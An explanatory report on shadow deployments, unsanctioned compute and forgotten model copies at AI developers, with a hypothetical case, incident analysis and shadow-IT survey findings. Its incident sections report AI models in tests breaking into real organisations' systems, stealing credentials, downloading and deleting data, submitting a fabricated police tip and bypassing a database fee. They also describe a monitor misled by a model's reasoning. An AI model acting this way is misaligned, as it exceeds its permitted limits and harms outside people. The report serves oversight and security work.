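# Shadow deployments and unsanctioned compute left by trusted staff at AI developers

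## What staff leave behind at an AI developer

A shadow deployment is a running AI model or service that is missing from its organisation's approval, inventory or monitoring process. At an AI developer, it can begin as ordinary work. An employee sets up a test, gets the result and moves on, but the test keeps running. The processor time it keeps using is unsanctioned compute, meaning time spent on work that nobody with authority has approved or whose approval has lapsed. AI developers have published little about how many of these deployments they have, how they look for them or what they miss.

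The wider problem is older than AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls it shadow IT. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) defines the term as unknown assets that people use within an organisation for business purposes, and its examples include cloud accounts that developers use for testing and code in unmanaged repositories. IBM's *What is shadow IT?* leaves out anything that attackers plant. "Shadow AI" usually means something else again. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the worry is staff who paste company data into outside AI services, whereas a shadow deployment runs the developer's own models or code. (Software engineers also say "shadow deployment" for a planned technique, in which a new version of a service receives copies of live traffic and its answers go nowhere.)

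Leftovers at an AI developer take three main forms. An undocumented environment is a cloud account, cluster, test system or sandbox that is missing from the inventory or differs from its description there. An example is a cloud account that an engineer opened for a two-day load test and never reported. An orphaned job is a process or reservation that continues although no current employee is responsible for it, such as a script that still submits the same evaluation every night a year after its author left. A quiet fork is a separate copy of code or a model that no longer receives the original's fixes, restrictions or monitoring. If a safety team retrains a model to stop giving dangerous advice, a copy in someone's home directory will still give it. An unused fork on a disk is not yet a deployment, but anyone with access to it and enough hardware can deploy it.

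### How a developer hands out GPUs, logins and weights

AI research runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which a developer pools in shared clusters. A scheduler assigns each job to machines and records the assignment. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two such clusters at Meta. One had about 16,000 GPUs and received roughly 7,200 jobs a day, and the other had about 8,000 GPUs and received roughly 4,400. Each project has a quota. A researcher submits a script that requests a number of GPUs, and Slurm, the scheduler Meta uses, starts the job when its turn comes. Jobs can run for at most seven days.

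Under that rule, a forgotten job ends within a week unless something resubmits it. Leftovers that last for months are therefore more likely to be jobs that are resubmitted automatically, or services on machines the scheduler does not control. Other developers may have looser limits.

The scheduler keeps detailed records of jobs. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, Slurm's reporting command, lists more than a hundred fields, including the user name, the account the job ran under, the start and end times and the working directory. No field is dedicated to the model a job ran or the person responsible for it today. A free-text comment could hold both if administrators have enabled comment storage and somebody fills it in.

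Access is managed differently for people and programs. Google Cloud's guide to service accounts describes the usual "joiner-mover-leaver" process for people: the company creates a login when someone joins, updates it when they change department, and suspends or deletes it when they leave. A service account is an identity for software and belongs to no particular employee. Google Cloud advises customers to manage it as part of the machine or application that uses it. Kubernetes, a system for running services across many machines, separates people and programs further. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists it among OpenAI's tools. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the cluster's central server holds service accounts but, by default, no accounts for people. Recent versions give each service short-lived credentials and renew them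 automatically, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential but also means that a forgotten service keeps receiving new ones.

These leftovers differ from a forgotten web server because they can include a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A training job regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. Kokolis and colleagues explain that Meta's clusters keep checkpoints in storage that outlasts the job, and that one of the storage systems also holds researchers' home directories. In a 2024 post on securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI described tighter rules for storage that contains weights, under which several people must approve access and the permission expires. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own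 hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common.

Models used internally also behave differently from public products. A public chatbot is trained to refuse harmful requests, and it has content filters and metered, logged access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that employees may be able to change a model's instructions or connect it to other tools. Internal versions also fork and change continuously, without the checkpoint that a product release provides.

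### One endpoint, from test to leftover

In a hypothetical example, a researcher named Ruth tests models for dangerous abilities at an AI developer that rents machines from Google Cloud. On 2 March her manager approves a two-week test of a helpful-only model.

Ruth opens a new cloud project, creates a storage folder in it and copies a checkpoint there. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the provider always logs administrative actions, but for nearly all services it logs the reading and writing of stored data only if the customer turns that on. With the default settings, the log shows that Ruth created a folder but not that she put a model's weights in it. (A developer worried about theft would probably have changed the setting.) The company's list of models still includes only the original. If Ruth's permission to read the original expires on schedule, as it might under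 OpenAI's rules, the copy stays where it is.

Next she starts an endpoint, a network address where colleagues' programs can send prompts and get answers. It runs on a rented server with eight GPUs, under a service account. The endpoint is easy to find at this point because the server appears in the provider's live list of machines and on the bill, and the log lists Ruth as its creator. The scheduler has no record of it because the server is outside the research cluster. The endpoint's later actions in the cloud, such as saving its results, appear in the logs under the service account's name. Google Cloud warns that these logs do not identify the application, so if several programs share the account, the company may be unable to tell which one acted.

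The test ends in the middle of March. Ruth leaves the server up for one more comparison and never gets round to it.

On 15 June Ruth changes teams. The company updates her login and removes her access to the old team's projects, so she can no longer switch the endpoint off herself. The endpoint still appears on the live list and the bill. The old team's notes still give Ruth as the contact, which is now wrong. Whether the log of the endpoint's creation survives depends on the provider and the settings. AWS, for example, says its customers can view the last 90 days of account activity without any setup, but more than 100 days have passed since the endpoint was created.

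Ruth leaves the company at the end of September, and the company suspends her login. The server keeps running, the charges continue, and the service account stays active. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* notes that Slurm would usually keep her old user entry and flag it as deleted, but administrators can purge old job records, and none of hers mentioned the endpoint. A search for abandoned accounts may not help either. Google Cloud's *Find unused service accounts* describes a tool that flags accounts that have not authenticated for 90 days, and Ruth's endpoint authenticates every night to save a log file. The tool can also report an account as unused while programs are still reaching it through certain keys.

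By October the cloud project is an undocumented environment, the checkpoint is a quiet fork and the endpoint is an orphaned job. Records still show the machine and its cost for each one, but those linking it to a person and a purpose are out of date or gone.

### Approved, recorded, monitored, owned

Ruth's old colleagues could honestly give different answers about whether her endpoint was "known", because the word can mean approved, recorded, monitored or owned, and a deployment can be any one of these without the others. A deployment is approved if someone with authority has allowed this use and the permission still holds. It is recorded if an inventory contains an entry that matches what is running. It is monitored if people or software check what it does, for example by logging prompts and answers. It is owned if a current employee or team is responsible for it.

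| Example | Approved | Recorded | Monitored | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director signs off a year-long pilot; the team runs it in an unlisted cloud account, then disbands | Yes | No | No | No |
| A weekly scan adds an unknown server to the inventory and nobody follows it up | No | Yes | No | No |
| A company-wide filter logs all prompts, including those to an unlisted endpoint whose creator has left | No | No | Yes | No |
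| An engineer runs a private experiment, remembers it and would answer for it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ruth's endpoint in October | Lapsed | As a machine only | No | No |

Partial checks and records cause most of the confusion. Kokolis and colleagues describe automatic health checks that run every five minutes on Meta's clusters. These catch a faulty GPU quickly but don't show what a healthy one is running. Ownership records can also mislead, because a contact name in a description field may be correct when someone enters it but later go out of date. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, asks for both an authoritative registry and an owner of record for every machine identity. Asking for both makes sense, since an entry with Ruth's name in it would meet a requirement for a registry alone.

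### What can go wrong

Waste is the most certain harm and probably the least serious. Meta's clusters were fully loaded, so a GPU doing nothing useful would keep somebody else waiting. But Ruth's eight GPUs would take up only about 64,000 GPU-hours in eleven months (a GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour). The records that Kokolis and colleagues analysed cover a period of the same length and contain more than 150 million GPU-hours. Ruth's GPUs would account for about 0.04 per cent of that, far too little to notice in a total.

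Unlisted copies of the company's serving software also miss security fixes, because the company patches only the copies on its list. The NCSC says that an organisation cannot assume firewalls, multi-factor authentication or other standard controls are in place on shadow IT. It adds that any given asset might carry no risk or a critical one, and the organisation doesn't know which.

An unpatched machine that nobody watches is easy for an attacker to break into, and its service account makes it a more valuable target. According to Google Cloud, anyone who can run commands on a server can act with the permissions of the account attached to it. Such accounts tend to collect permissions over time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* warns that identities left over from finished tasks can serve as back doors for long periods. At an AI developer,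 the attacker may be able to steal the model itself. In an article on the theft of model weights, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists extra copies that lack monitoring and oversight as one of the attack routes.

Ruth's endpoint could also cause harm without an attacker. Her model answers any request, and the endpoint has none of the filters or logging that a public product would have. A colleague who finds the address could use the model for something the company forbids, or connect it to another system without realising which version it is. The severity would depend almost entirely on what the model can do and who can reach it.

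Finally, the company may unknowingly give regulators false assurance. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also disclose what share of internal computing goes to models deployed internally, roughly how many employees have access and which safeguards apply. To report any of this accurately, the company needs a complete list of what is running. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators cannot compile such a list independently.

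Some definitions of internal deployment could also exclude forgotten systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts any deployment of an AI system within the company that develops it. Charnock and colleagues count models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use them too. Kwon and Casper describe a deployed system as one that performs tasks and generates value. An idle endpoint that nobody remembers does no privileged work and generates no value, so a developer could leave it out under either of the last two definitions, even after discovering it.

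### Well-meaning staff and malicious insiders

Ruth meant no harm and hid nothing, whereas an employee who sets out to steal a model means harm and will usually try to hide it. The NCSC says that shadow IT is rarely the result of malicious intent and normally comes from people struggling to do their work with the tools they have. But whether someone hides their work doesn't always show whether they mean harm. A well-meaning engineer might give a job a misleading name to keep GPUs that a manager would otherwise reclaim, and a thief might work openly with the permissions their role gives them.

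Concealment affects detection more than intent does. If nobody has hidden anything, simple checks have a fair chance of finding what was left, such as comparing the live list of machines with the inventory, reviewing the bill, or asking the old team. Someone who is hiding a deployment can choose plausible names and act through a shared service account, which Google Cloud lists among the ways attackers obscure their identity. A search then has to rely on measurements that the person cannot edit, such as power draw or network traffic. A method that finds most forgotten endpoints may therefore find few hidden ones, so its success rate on one kind should not be assumed for the other.

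Intent matters more after a discovery. The NCSC advises organisations not to blame staff for shadow IT, because colleagues who see someone punished will keep quiet about their own. A harsh response could therefore lead staff to hide leftover systems they would otherwise have left in the open.

### When an agent did the work

Staff can now hand much of this setup to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent told to "test the new checkpoint" may copy files, start a server and finish its run without shutting the server down. The leftovers are the same as Ruth's, except that the logs record a different creator.

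*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if the agent works with an employee's credentials, its actions are indistinguishable from that person's in every log. The employee may never have known that the server existed, so the easiest check, asking the named creator, can fail even while that person still works there. Giving the agent a service account brings back the weaknesses in Ruth's story. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews, and adds that an agent chooses its actions as it runs and can delegate to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two more ways to lose track of who is responsible: an agent serves several people and the records do not show for whom it did each task, or the identity system never links the agent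 to an accountable person.

An agent used for cleanup can target the wrong job. In an incident Anthropic adapted from its internal log, according to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the cluster job with the most similar name. A safeguard blocked the deletion.

As a technical remedy, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that identify both the person who delegated a task and the agent that performs it. The record of the endpoint's creation would then name both Ruth and the agent, but not who is responsible for the endpoint after Ruth leaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves that decision to the organisation, which must have a clear policy on whether an agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval when the agent outlives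 the session that authorised it.

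## Incident reports from AI developers

Ruth's endpoint is hypothetical, and none of the published incidents below matches it exactly. The closest involves an old test environment at Microsoft that intruders used to reach the company's email. The best documented involve test machines that were connected to the internet although Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, believed they were not. The dates in these cases suggest roughly how long a neglected or wrongly described system can go unnoticed.

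### Microsoft's old test tenant

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft's security team detected intruders in the company's corporate systems. *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), Microsoft's guidance for other defenders, traces the intrusion to an old test tenant (a self-contained space in Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings) that was separate from production. The intruders, whom the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password to an account there, which was enough to get in because the account lacked multi-factor authentication.

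From there the intruders found an old test application with high-level access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Such an application works much like a service account, and they used it to give their own programs access to staff mailboxes. A news story, TechTarget's *Microsoft*, dates their first use of the test account to November 2023, so they had between six and ten weeks before Microsoft noticed. The story adds that they reached a very small percentage of corporate mailboxes, including some belonging to senior leaders.

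How old the tenant was by then is unclear. Microsoft gives no creator, creation date or purpose for it or for the application, and does not mention whether either was in an inventory. The people responsible may have known about the tenant all along and never updated it. Microsoft does remark that if "the same team" deployed it today, mandatory policy would ensure multi-factor authentication and other protections. But a rule for new tenants protects an old one only if somebody goes back to it. (Microsoft did later clean up unused tenants.)

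Microsoft identified the attack from activity logs in its email service, helped by what it already knew about the group. If the intruders had never touched a mailbox, nobody would have had a reason from those logs to look at an old test environment. Microsoft recommends that other organisations run checks that don't depend on an intruder, such as auditing the privileges of every identity, whether a person or a program, and looking harder at any that are unknown or no longer in use. An audit like that could have found the forgotten test application before the attack.

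The intruders took email, and Microsoft did not report that any AI model was involved. But the same method would work at any AI developer, because an old test application could just as easily have permission to read a folder of model checkpoints.

### Test machines that were online by mistake

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can carry out cyberattacks. In a common test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. Anthropic started running these tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added others since. Outside companies build some of the challenges because they can offer more varied scenarios and an independent view.

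Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes incidents in exercises built by the company Irregular. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew about the connection. In three exercises, a model instructed to attack a fictional target broke into a real organisation's systems instead.

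In the case that Anthropic considered most serious in July, the model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a harmful package was available for about an hour on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The third involved a company's application on the open internet. The exercises ran on separate infrastructure with no route to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, so the damage was to outsiders.

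A current team was running these exercises on purpose, so they were not leftovers, and Anthropic had a transcript of every run. They count as undocumented environments only because they differed from their recorded description. An inventory check would have been little help unless someone tested the connection as well as confirming that each machine was on the list.

The earliest of the three intrusions happened in April. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed, although the evidence was in the transcripts from then on, and some included model output identifying the company it had reached as real. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and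 had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 runs.

The April intrusion therefore went unnoticed for about three months or slightly more, but came to light within two days once someone looked. The delay depended mainly on when someone decided to search, rather than on how hard the evidence was to find. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the search could have started much later.

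The victims were no quicker to notice. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected anything. PyPI's automatic security checks had removed the harmful package, but this did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection. An outsider who deals with a symptom usually has no reason to trace it to a misconfigured machine at another company.

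Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, the month of that first intrusion. The company retired old infrastructure configurations, cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

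A search for forgotten assets would include several of those measures, yet they missed these machines. Anthropic acknowledges that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, the company reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the fact. It had relied largely on one safeguard to keep models off the internet, the configuration of the environment, and that configuration was wrong. A clean-up can cover only the systems its organisers think to include, and they can easily leave out a contractor's test machines.

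### The intrusion that the first search missed

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic reported it in September. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set from machines that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was preparing to investigate. The fourth intrusion had gone unnoticed for six to eight months, roughly twice as long as the April one.

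Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Checking whether a search finds the known incidents again is a sensible test, but a weak one with only four incidents. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to catch than an unfamiliar incident would be. The first scan could detect an open connection only if the model had left some sign of finding or using it. No search of transcripts can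 find a system that keeps none, so it would miss Ruth's endpoint.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, in which the models received a false description of their surroundings and acted on it. By September it had concluded that the models also discounted good evidence that the systems were real. For the most serious case, the July report had mentioned stolen login details and database access, and the September report added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

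The false description can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A machine's isolation has to be checked on the network, because the environment's label and the model's account of it may both be wrong in the same way.

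The changes Anthropic announced in August included a rule that cyber evaluations should have no internet access by default and that someone should verify this before each one begins. A classifier now monitors for unexpected internet access by a model, and ends the task and alerts a person if it detects any. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to similar practices. These measures would have directly addressed the January and April failures. An incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August had a different origin, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

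Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the new ones, a smaller measure that is closer to Ruth's case. An agent that someone starts outside the usual safeguards could easily become a shadow deployment, even if that person meant no harm. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this has happened.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

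On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, some involving websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

The best-documented incident is a false tip about a homicide. According to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from the news site account Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the police, and the model made up a sighting and submitted it.

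The internet connection in this test was intentional, but Anthropic had failed to set clear limits on what the model could do with it, so the case provides little evidence about inventories. It is useful here for its dates. The police department logged the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the day Anthropic told the police, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, but they called the delay unacceptable.

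The model sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its July review, and Anthropic found the tip 19 days after publishing the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The search may not have covered the run. It may also have covered the run without counting it, because Anthropic was reporting only cases about as serious as the four intrusions, and a tip in a spam folder is less serious. In either case, a result of "no others" applies only to the kind of case the search was designed to find. A developer searching for stolen weights could miss an idle endpoint in the same way.

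Another of the October cases arose from ordinary staff work. Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee during a statistics project by an Anthropic researcher, who presumably wanted only the statistics.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure, which implies that at least some of them had been running elsewhere. Anthropic may still have known about those agents, since a team's own servers can be on an inventory and have an owner. Central management should make it easier to list every running agent, provided that staff can't easily start one outside it.

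### How long the problems lasted and who found them

In a similar incident in May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google says the model stopped each time. Bot Mutiny notes that Google did not disclose the incident until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, and the news came out in September.

| Case | Form | Time before discovery | Who found it, and how |
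|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test tenant | Old test environment and application with live permissions | 6 to 10 weeks after intruders first used it | Microsoft's security team, from email logs |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | Test machines wrongly described as offline | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | The same | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic, while assembling transcripts for METR |
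| Philadelphia police tip | Approved test with loosely drawn limits | 72 days | Anthropic |
| Google's test in May | Cybersecurity test that reached real companies | Not known; public after about 4 months | Not known; a newspaper's enquiry prompted disclosure |

The times in the table start when a person or model first misused the system. For a forgotten asset, the most important date is when the system was created or first went wrong, but Microsoft gives no creation date for its tenant, and Anthropic's July report does not give the date when the machines were first misconfigured. The true lifetimes are therefore at least as long as the times shown and could be far longer. Ruth's endpoint had been running for more than six months by October without anyone misusing it, and a table like this would count none of that time.

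The same partner built all four of the Anthropic test environments, and each had the same basic fault. At least one environment had the fault in January and at least one had it in April, but nobody had noticed it by mid-July. This looks like a long-standing misunderstanding that no routine check was designed to catch, rather than a single slip.

In most of these cases the developer found the problem itself. But where it is known what prompted the discovery, it was something other than a routine check. Microsoft noticed an attack in progress, and Anthropic looked first because of a rival's announcement and later because METR needed transcripts. No one found any of these problems by comparing an inventory with what was running. This doesn't show that such comparisons fail, because a routine check that worked would have removed the problem before it became an incident that anyone could report.

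None of these cases is known to involve a compute job left by a departed employee or a forgotten copy of a model. Anthropic's and Google's tests were current work. Microsoft's tenant may have remained after its creators left the company, but Microsoft does not say so. Evidence about systems that remain after their owners leave comes from other kinds of sources, such as intrusions through former employees' accounts, or records at H Company, an AI company, of GPU memory held by processes that had vanished.

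### Why the public cases give no rate

These incidents can't be used to estimate how many forgotten or misdescribed systems AI developers have. Each became public because a system affected people outside the team that ran it. An idle endpoint or a checkpoint that nobody opens has no such effect, so it produces no incident report.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose developers have N such systems. A share h of them cause noticeable harm, developers trace a share d of those back to the system, and they publish a share p of what they trace. The expected number of public cases is then

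K = N × h × d × p.

If five cases are public, the total number of unsanctioned systems would be about 200 if one in ten causes noticeable harm, developers trace half of those, and they publish half of what they trace. The total would be about 100,000 if only one in a thousand causes noticeable harm and developers trace half of those but publish only a tenth of what they trace. These shares are invented, but the incident reports give no good reason to prefer one set to the other. The reports show that such systems exist and can do harm, but they barely narrow down the total.

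There is some direct evidence that harmless cases go largely unreported. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations in August, it found that models had used various other misconfigurations in its test environments, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic mentioned these in one sentence, without a count, while the four intrusions received long reports of their own. That is a reasonable use of the company's time, but anyone counting incident reports would miss what may well be the most common kind of fault.

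The lifetimes have a similar problem. The table omits systems that nobody has found yet, and those may be the oldest. The longest known delay for Anthropic's test machines was less than four months until August 2026, when the January case surfaced and doubled it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because systems that run for longer have more chances to cause an incident and become public. Since the size of both biases is unknown, an average of the times in the table would mean very little.

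The reports also don't allow a fair comparison between companies. Anthropic accounts for most of the cases here largely because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer that never looked would have nothing to report, and Google's case might have stayed private if a newspaper had not asked about it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, told Bot Mutiny that he welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in October but that it showed the need for independent verification. METR's investigation, with access to transcripts and permission for Anthropic's employees to share confidential information, is a step in that direction, but it concerns incidents that Anthropic had already found.

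Even the reports that give totals do not give the ones needed to work out what share of test environments were wrongly described. The first three intrusions involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. All four intrusions involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. These rates describe almost the same events but differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, because the wider search included a vast number of transcripts that were unlikely to contain an intrusion. Neither rate shows how common the misconfigured environments were, since one misconfigured machine could host thousands of runs in which the model stayed within the exercise, and each of those runs would make the fault look rarer.

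Anthropic has published one figure with a more useful denominator. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the reinforcement learning environments it had in production. In these environments, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that several misconfigurations had led some training runs to use the model's written reasoning in a way the company tries to avoid. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and had every repaired environment certified again.

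That proportion is far higher than any count of public incidents would suggest, and it came from checking a whole population of environments instead of waiting for harm. It is not an estimate of forgotten systems, because the environments were in active use and had owners, whom Anthropic asked to test and fix them. The faults also ranged from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat, and only some were misconfigurations. Some faults persisted after detection because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Reviewers would not have been warned at all about an environment missing from the production list, and it would have had no owner to fix it.

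## Interviews and surveys on why staff build outside approved systems

Incident reports rarely include the reason someone worked outside approved systems. Researchers who study shadow IT have asked employees directly, but most of those employees were using ordinary office software, and none of the studies below took place at an AI developer.

The fullest account of motives comes from a Dutch professional services firm with more than 5,000 employees. Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, surveyed 450 people there and interviewed 32. The firm's policy told staff to do their work with company tools, although they could install other software after typing in a reason. Depending on the kind of tool and the purpose, up to 63 per cent of respondents had used something unapproved. (One of the purposes was personal use of a work computer, which matters less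 here.)

Universities are closer to a research laboratory. Van Acken, Gadellaa and colleagues interviewed 11 IT and security experts at Dutch universities and colleges for *The Unknown Unknown* (2023). Six mentioned unmanaged PCs, and four mentioned servers. One described researchers who write their own software and put it into production, adding that "we don't actually know what they are doing". Another recalled a server without security patches that would have been an easy target. These are about the closest examples in the research to Ruth's endpoint, but the experts were describing other people's systems and could only guess why people had built them.

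*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review of the wider literature. It sorts the findings of 107 publications into causes, outcomes and governance, and distinguishes shadow IT, which a team hides from the IT department, from "business-managed IT", which a team runs itself but openly.

### From an urgent task to an unapproved system

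The usual explanation has five steps: an employee has an urgent task, the approved route is slow or the approved tool unsuitable, the employee has the skill to set up something else, the risk looks small, and colleagues already do the same. Each step has some support, but none of these studies follows the same people through all five.

Time pressure was among the rarer reasons that van Acken and colleagues heard from their 32 interviewees at the Dutch firm. Ten said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked, eight mentioned habit and five described a workaround to get something finished. Five interviewees were willing to bend rules to meet a deadline, and one of them explained that "the show must go on". In a much larger survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), strain at work and careless use of AI had a correlation of 0.31. This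 modest link accounts for about a tenth of the variation and doesn't show which came first.

There is more support for the explanation that the official route is slow or unsuitable. In the review by Klotz and colleagues, 41 per cent of publications mention shortcomings in official systems, the same share mention a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business, and 21 per cent mention slowness. These percentages measure how often researchers discuss a cause, not how many employees it affects. The review also cites a result that doesn't fit this explanation well. Haag and others found that people who used shadow systems rated the official system as no less useful than non-users did.

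Many employees never try the official route, so they do not find out how slow it is. Staff at the Dutch firm seldom used the online desk where they could submit a tool for approval. One interviewee said "I don't even know who IT is" and worried about being refused if they asked. Seventeen of the 32 were unfamiliar with the policy, so they were not deliberately rejecting the approved route.

Technical skill can make staff more or less likely to build outside approved systems. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* reports that, among the German executives, confidence in their own IT abilities outweighed both security awareness and a strong policy. The Italians responded to the policy much as the researchers had predicted. At the Dutch firm, by contrast, eight interviewees were more cautious because they knew more about technology.

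Most of the 32 interviewees knew that unapproved tools carry risks. Twenty-three mentioned data leaks and 14 mentioned malware, often before describing their own unapproved tools. They seem to have accepted that such tools are risky in general but made an exception for their own. Six assumed that the company's security systems would catch anything harmful, and five trusted a tool because their team had used it for years without trouble. Someone who half-remembers an old test server could just as easily assume that security would have contacted them if it were a problem.

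Criminologists call such reasoning neutralisation: people use excuses to break a rule without feeling like rule-breakers. Haag and Eckhardt (2015), in *Justifying Shadow IT Usage*, proposed an experiment on three of these excuses: the work was necessary, nobody was hurt, and the rule was unfair. There is better evidence for a fourth, the "metaphor of the ledger", in which people feel their good work makes up for an occasional breach. Most studies in this field measure only intentions, but *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence* (2017), which surveyed employees at four organisations, found that this excuse predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and actual use.

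Colleagues matter too. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, an online survey that recruited mainly through LinkedIn, found that people were more inclined to use shadow IT if those around them approved. *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers* (Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz, 2019) found that how far users accepted excuses depended on how much rule-breaking they saw in others. It is hard to tell whether other people's rule-breaking leads staff to use shadow IT or only gives them an excuse, since people who break a rule have a reason to believe that everyone does. But some teams at the Dutch firm had passed unapproved tools on to new members for years, and a newcomer may never learn that such a tool is unofficial.

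### Unapproved AI tools at work

Since 2025 several large surveys have asked about AI specifically. The biggest, led by the University of Melbourne in collaboration with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Companies with something to sell sponsored most of the others. MarketingProfs describes a poll by the cybersecurity news site Cybernews, Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo, and HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports an online poll by the careers site Resume Now.

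| Survey and sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Over 32,000 workers, 47 countries | 44% of those who use AI at work have broken their employer's policies with it |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 US workers | 59% use AI tools their employer hasn't approved |
| Lenovo, 2025–26 | 6,000 staff of large organisations | Between a fifth and a third use AI outside the IT department's control |
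| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 workers | 76% use AI tools they found themselves |

The results range from a fifth to three-quarters mainly because the questions differ. An employer may, for example, allow a tool that someone found independently. In the Cybernews poll, 57 per cent of those using unapproved tools said that their manager knew and supported it, so "unapproved" does not always mean against a manager's wishes. An IT department searching for unlisted systems might therefore learn a lot by asking line managers.

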